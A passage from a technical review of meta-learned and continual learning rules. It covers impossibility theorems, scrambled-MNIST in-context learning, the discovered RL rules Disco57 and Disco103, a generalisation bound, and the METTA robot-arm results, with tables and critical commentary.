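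Lee and colleagues, who developed SB-MCL, infer from the theorem that a universal continual learning algorithm is impossible if P ≠ NP. They recommend choosing a domain and meta-training a rule for it, and compare this with people, who are good at learning new faces but may be worse at memorising random digits. The theorem gives this advice little support, though the advice may well be good. It rules out a fast algorithm that is perfect on every sequence, but a rule can fall far short of that and still be useful. For example, a rule could do well on nearly all natural streams and fail the theorem's standard because it does badly on one task in one stream. Knoblauch and colleagues, who proved the theorem, point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guarantees, and that nobody had tried to derive one for continual learning. The theorem also applies to every rule,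 so it can't explain why GeMCL handled MNIST digits after meta-training on Omniglot and OML did not.

Knoblauch and colleagues' second theorem may matter more in practice. It shows that, under some further conditions, an optimal learner needs perfect memory, meaning that it can use what it has stored to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that still works for all earlier tasks. In the two-weight example, it has to remember the whole line $w_1+w_2=2$, not just the point $(1,1)$. They use this to explain why replay tends to beat penalties on weight changes.

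Krishnan and Balaprakash (2020), in *Meta Continual Learning via Dynamic Programming*, reach another pessimistic conclusion. They add up the losses $\ell$ on all past tasks, each with a weight $\gamma$:

$$J(t)=\int_0^t\gamma(\tau)\,\ell(\tau)\,d\tau$$

If every task keeps the same weight and no loss falls below some positive minimum, the total loss grows without limit on an endless stream. They conclude that no method can perform perfectly on all earlier tasks. But the assumption about the minimum loss already rules out perfect performance, and the average loss can stay low while the total grows. A learner with a loss of 0.01 on every task has a total of 1 after 100 tasks and 10 after 1,000, while its average stays at 0.01.

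Their analysis of changing inputs is more relevant to transfer. It guarantees stable learning only while the size of the input change times the cost function's sensitivity to the input stays below 1. They expect a jump from images to text to break this condition. Their method would then lose its guarantee, though it might still learn.

### From memorising tasks to learning them

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied the number of practice tasks without collecting any new images. They turned a dataset such as MNIST into many tasks, with task $k$ consisting of the pairs

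$$\big(A^{(k)}x_i,\;\rho^{(k)}(y_i)\big)$$

Each task $k$ has a random matrix $A^{(k)}$, which scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, and a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$, which reassigns the ten labels. A Transformer processed a series of examples from one task, predicting each label before receiving it. Its weights stayed fixed during the series, so any improvement in its predictions had to come from the earlier examples.

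The result depended on the number of tasks:

- With few tasks, the model memorised them. It gave the right label for the very first image, so its accuracy didn't rise within the series.
- With more tasks, accuracy rose within the series, but only on tasks from meta-training. The model was using the first examples to work out which known task it had in front of it.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also rose on new tasks, including tasks made from a different dataset.

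The table shows accuracy in per cent on the hundredth image, after practice on scrambled MNIST. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
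| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| VSML (recurrent, with shared weights) | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |

After being meta-trained only on digits, the Transformer learned to classify clothing and Japanese characters faster than gradient descent did. On Fashion-MNIST, it did as well as a Transformer meta-trained on Fashion-MNIST itself. This is good evidence that varied training tasks can produce a general learning rule, and it fits the earlier result that meta-overfitting nearly vanished when other Transformers were meta-trained on thousands of classes. In those experiments, random labels alone did not prevent memorising when there were only 60 classes. Scrambling the inputs as well seems to make memorising much harder.

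However, the new datasets differ less from the training data than they appear to, because scrambling removes the spatial structure of an image and turns both digits and clothing into lists of numbers that fall into ten groups. Scrambling also removes information that would help with photographs, which may partly explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 19%. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues scrambled features from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of raw pixels.

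Variety also makes meta-training harder. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau, and some runs with very many tasks were still on it after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened it. Giving part of each batch the same label permutation removed it, apparently because the model could then begin by memorising something easy. So when a learned rule fails to generalise, training may have stopped too early, even if the practice tasks were varied enough.

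### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The largest test of varied practice comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, trained a neural network to replace the hand-written loss function of such agents. The inner loop goes roughly like this:

1. An agent plays a game. It outputs probabilities for its actions, along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning.
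2. The rule network reads the actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's outputs.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards the targets.

The outer loop measures how well many agents perform after learning with the rule, then adjusts the rule network to improve their performance. The rule is then fixed, and new agents learn with it from scratch.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it without changes on two unseen collections: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections. Finally, they tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to discover either one. They report that the rules did well in unseen environments with very different observations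 and actions, and with much larger agents than those used in discovery. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments used for discovery.

This transfer is broader than any the image learners achieved. One reason may be that the agents still learn by gradient descent and the discovered rule only supplies the targets. Kirsch and colleagues note that methods with built-in gradient descent inherit its ability to work on many kinds of problems.

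The rule doesn't transfer equally well to every kind of agent. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, ran Disco103 with small networks that trained for only 4 million steps. On Atari, they received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, and with a new rule that had practised on 16 games made from random neural networks. The table shows mean scores over five agents, where higher is better:

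| Game | New rule before practice | New rule after practice | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 scored below DQN on four of the six games, although its practice set had included the image versions of all four Atari games. On Breakout it was hardly better than an untrained rule. A familiar game is evidently not enough if the agent, its inputs and its training time are all different. (Scores on Qbert and Seaquest varied widely between agents, so Disco103's lead there is uncertain.)

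The new rule improved with practice on all six games but stayed below DQN on each. On four held-out games from the same random generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Gaspard suggests that the practice games may have been too similar to each other, or that meta-training was too short. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best version, roughly 150 times as many as the new rule had, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

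### What a generalisation bound can predict

A bound from *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* makes the role of variety more precise. Suppose a rule with parameters $\eta$ has practised on $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each. $Z_i$ is the data of task $i$, and $W_i$ is the model that the rule produces from it. Then the expected gap between the loss on practice tasks and the loss on target tasks is at most

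$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2D(\tau\,\|\,\mu)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(\eta;Z_{1:n})}{nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\sum_i I(W_i;Z_i\mid\eta)}{nm}}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the loss varies.

In the first term, $D(\tau\,\|\,\mu)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the data of practice tasks $\tau$ differ from the data of target tasks $\mu$. It is zero if both have the same distribution. The term doesn't depend on $n$ or $m$, so more practice of the same kind can't reduce it.

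The second term measures how much information the rule contains about its practice data, so it is large when the rule has memorised its tasks. Adding tasks makes the term smaller, provided the rule doesn't memorise the new ones too.

The third term measures overfitting within a task, which is how much each model depends on the particular examples it learned from. It shrinks with more examples per task but not with more tasks, because the sum grows along with $n$.

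For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ can be 0.5. If the divergence is 0.02, the first term is 0.1, so the mismatch adds at most ten percentage points to the gap in error. If the divergence is 2, the first term is 1, and the bound is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

For really new data, the bound is usually useless, because the divergence is infinite whenever practice includes something that never occurs in the target data. Omniglot contains no Chinese characters, for example, yet GeMCL did well on it after practising on them. The divergence compares the raw data, while a rule may need only a few properties that both datasets share. So the bound can guarantee good results when the target is very close to practice, but it can't predict which rule will work on a new dataset or which differences matter.

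The same paper has a separate bound on error for cases where the practice tasks cover a broader range than the target. The bound sums a term for every practice task but divides only by the number of tasks related to the target, so adding unrelated tasks can make it looser. A looser bound doesn't mean a larger error, so this is consistent with the finding of Oh and colleagues that more varied environments helped. But it is a reason not to assume that all extra variety helps.

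### Robot tasks from unseen families

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to new kinds of task with a simulated robot arm. They used the Meta-World benchmark, which groups tasks into families such as pushing an object. Two of its versions, ML10 and ML45, test the agent on families it did not practice. In each trial, the agent makes several attempts at tasks from one family.

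METTA has two memories. One is a small network $f_M$ that learns during each attempt by taking gradient steps on its own weights:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_M\,\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a learned step size, and the key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ come from what the agent has just observed. If $f_M$ is linear, this is the delta rule that DeltaNet uses. The other memory stores a summary of each attempt, which the agent can attend to in later attempts.

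METTA succeeded more than half the time on the unseen families and beat the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. This is clear evidence of transfer beyond the practice families, but the learned memory updates may not be responsible for it. Performance on ML10 hardly changed when Najar and colleagues switched those updates off. The agent can see the goal in ML10, so adapting mostly means identifying the family. Without the summaries of earlier attempts, success on unseen families fell to about 30%.

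The memory updates made a large difference in a maze with rewards only at the goal, where the agent had to gather information as it explored. But the unseen maze tasks differed from the training tasks only in their start and goal positions. The maze experiment therefore gives the strongest evidence that the memory updates help, while the strongest evidence for transfer comes from a different experiment.

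The family also stays fixed throughout each trial, so the agent never has to remember one family while learning another. The network $f_M$ returns to its starting weights before each attempt. Najar and colleagues leave for future work environments that change over time.

### From one task to a sequence

Kirsch and colleagues also gave their Transformer examples from only one task at a time. A learning rule can pass such tests and still fail on a sequence of tasks, because some problems barely appear until there are many tasks.

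Errors can accumulate, for example. Suppose a learner forgets 1% of what it still knows about earlier tasks each time it learns a new one. A test with one task can't detect this, and in a test with two tasks the loss is too small to distinguish from random variation. After a hundred more tasks, only 37% is left. Training a rule only on single tasks also doesn't penalize this forgetting, and neither does training ACL without its third loss term.

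A stream also demands more of memory. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that memory size was a much better predictor of how well they learned than the number of trained parameters. In their tests, one task could use the whole memory, but if 20 tasks have to share it, each gets a twentieth on average, unless the tasks have something in common. This may be one reason ACL's accuracy fell as its streams got longer.

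A stream longer than those used in training is also a distribution shift, even if every task in it is familiar. The Transformer that Kirsch and colleagues used has a trained vector for each position in the series, but none for positions beyond the training length. They also point out that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples. Recurrent networks may accumulate errors over such a series, and Transformers need a great deal of computation. If the generalisation bound treats each whole stream as one task, and the training streams have ten tasks while the target streams have 500, the two distributions don't overlap and the divergence is infinite. METTA was trained on trials of five attempts and still worked with 25 on Meta-World, but all 25 came from one family, so the later summaries may mostly have repeated the earlier ones.

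Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested how the learning rule Disco103 performs when something changes in the middle of learning. The rule has a recurrent memory that persists while an agent trains. In Catch, a simple paddle game, this memory let agents learn with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal size. When Luo repeatedly reset the memory to zero, agents could no longer learn from rewards smaller than normal.

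Memory from the wrong conditions can do harm. Luo gave new agents the memory of an agent trained with very large rewards, then trained them with very small ones. The new agents scored 0.53 out of 1 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if it stayed fixed. With memory from an agent that had also trained with small rewards, they scored 0.90 and 0.93, respectively.

Luo also reversed the controls of Catch partway through training. Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN in this test came from the replay data. Its average score after the switch was 0.52 higher than DQN's when the two agents' replay buffers had different capacities, and so kept different amounts of experience with the old controls. With buffers of equal capacity, DQN led by 0.09, and emptying the buffer at the switch increased its lead to 0.32. These scores measure adaptation to the new controls, so an agent could score well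 even if it had completely forgotten the old ones.
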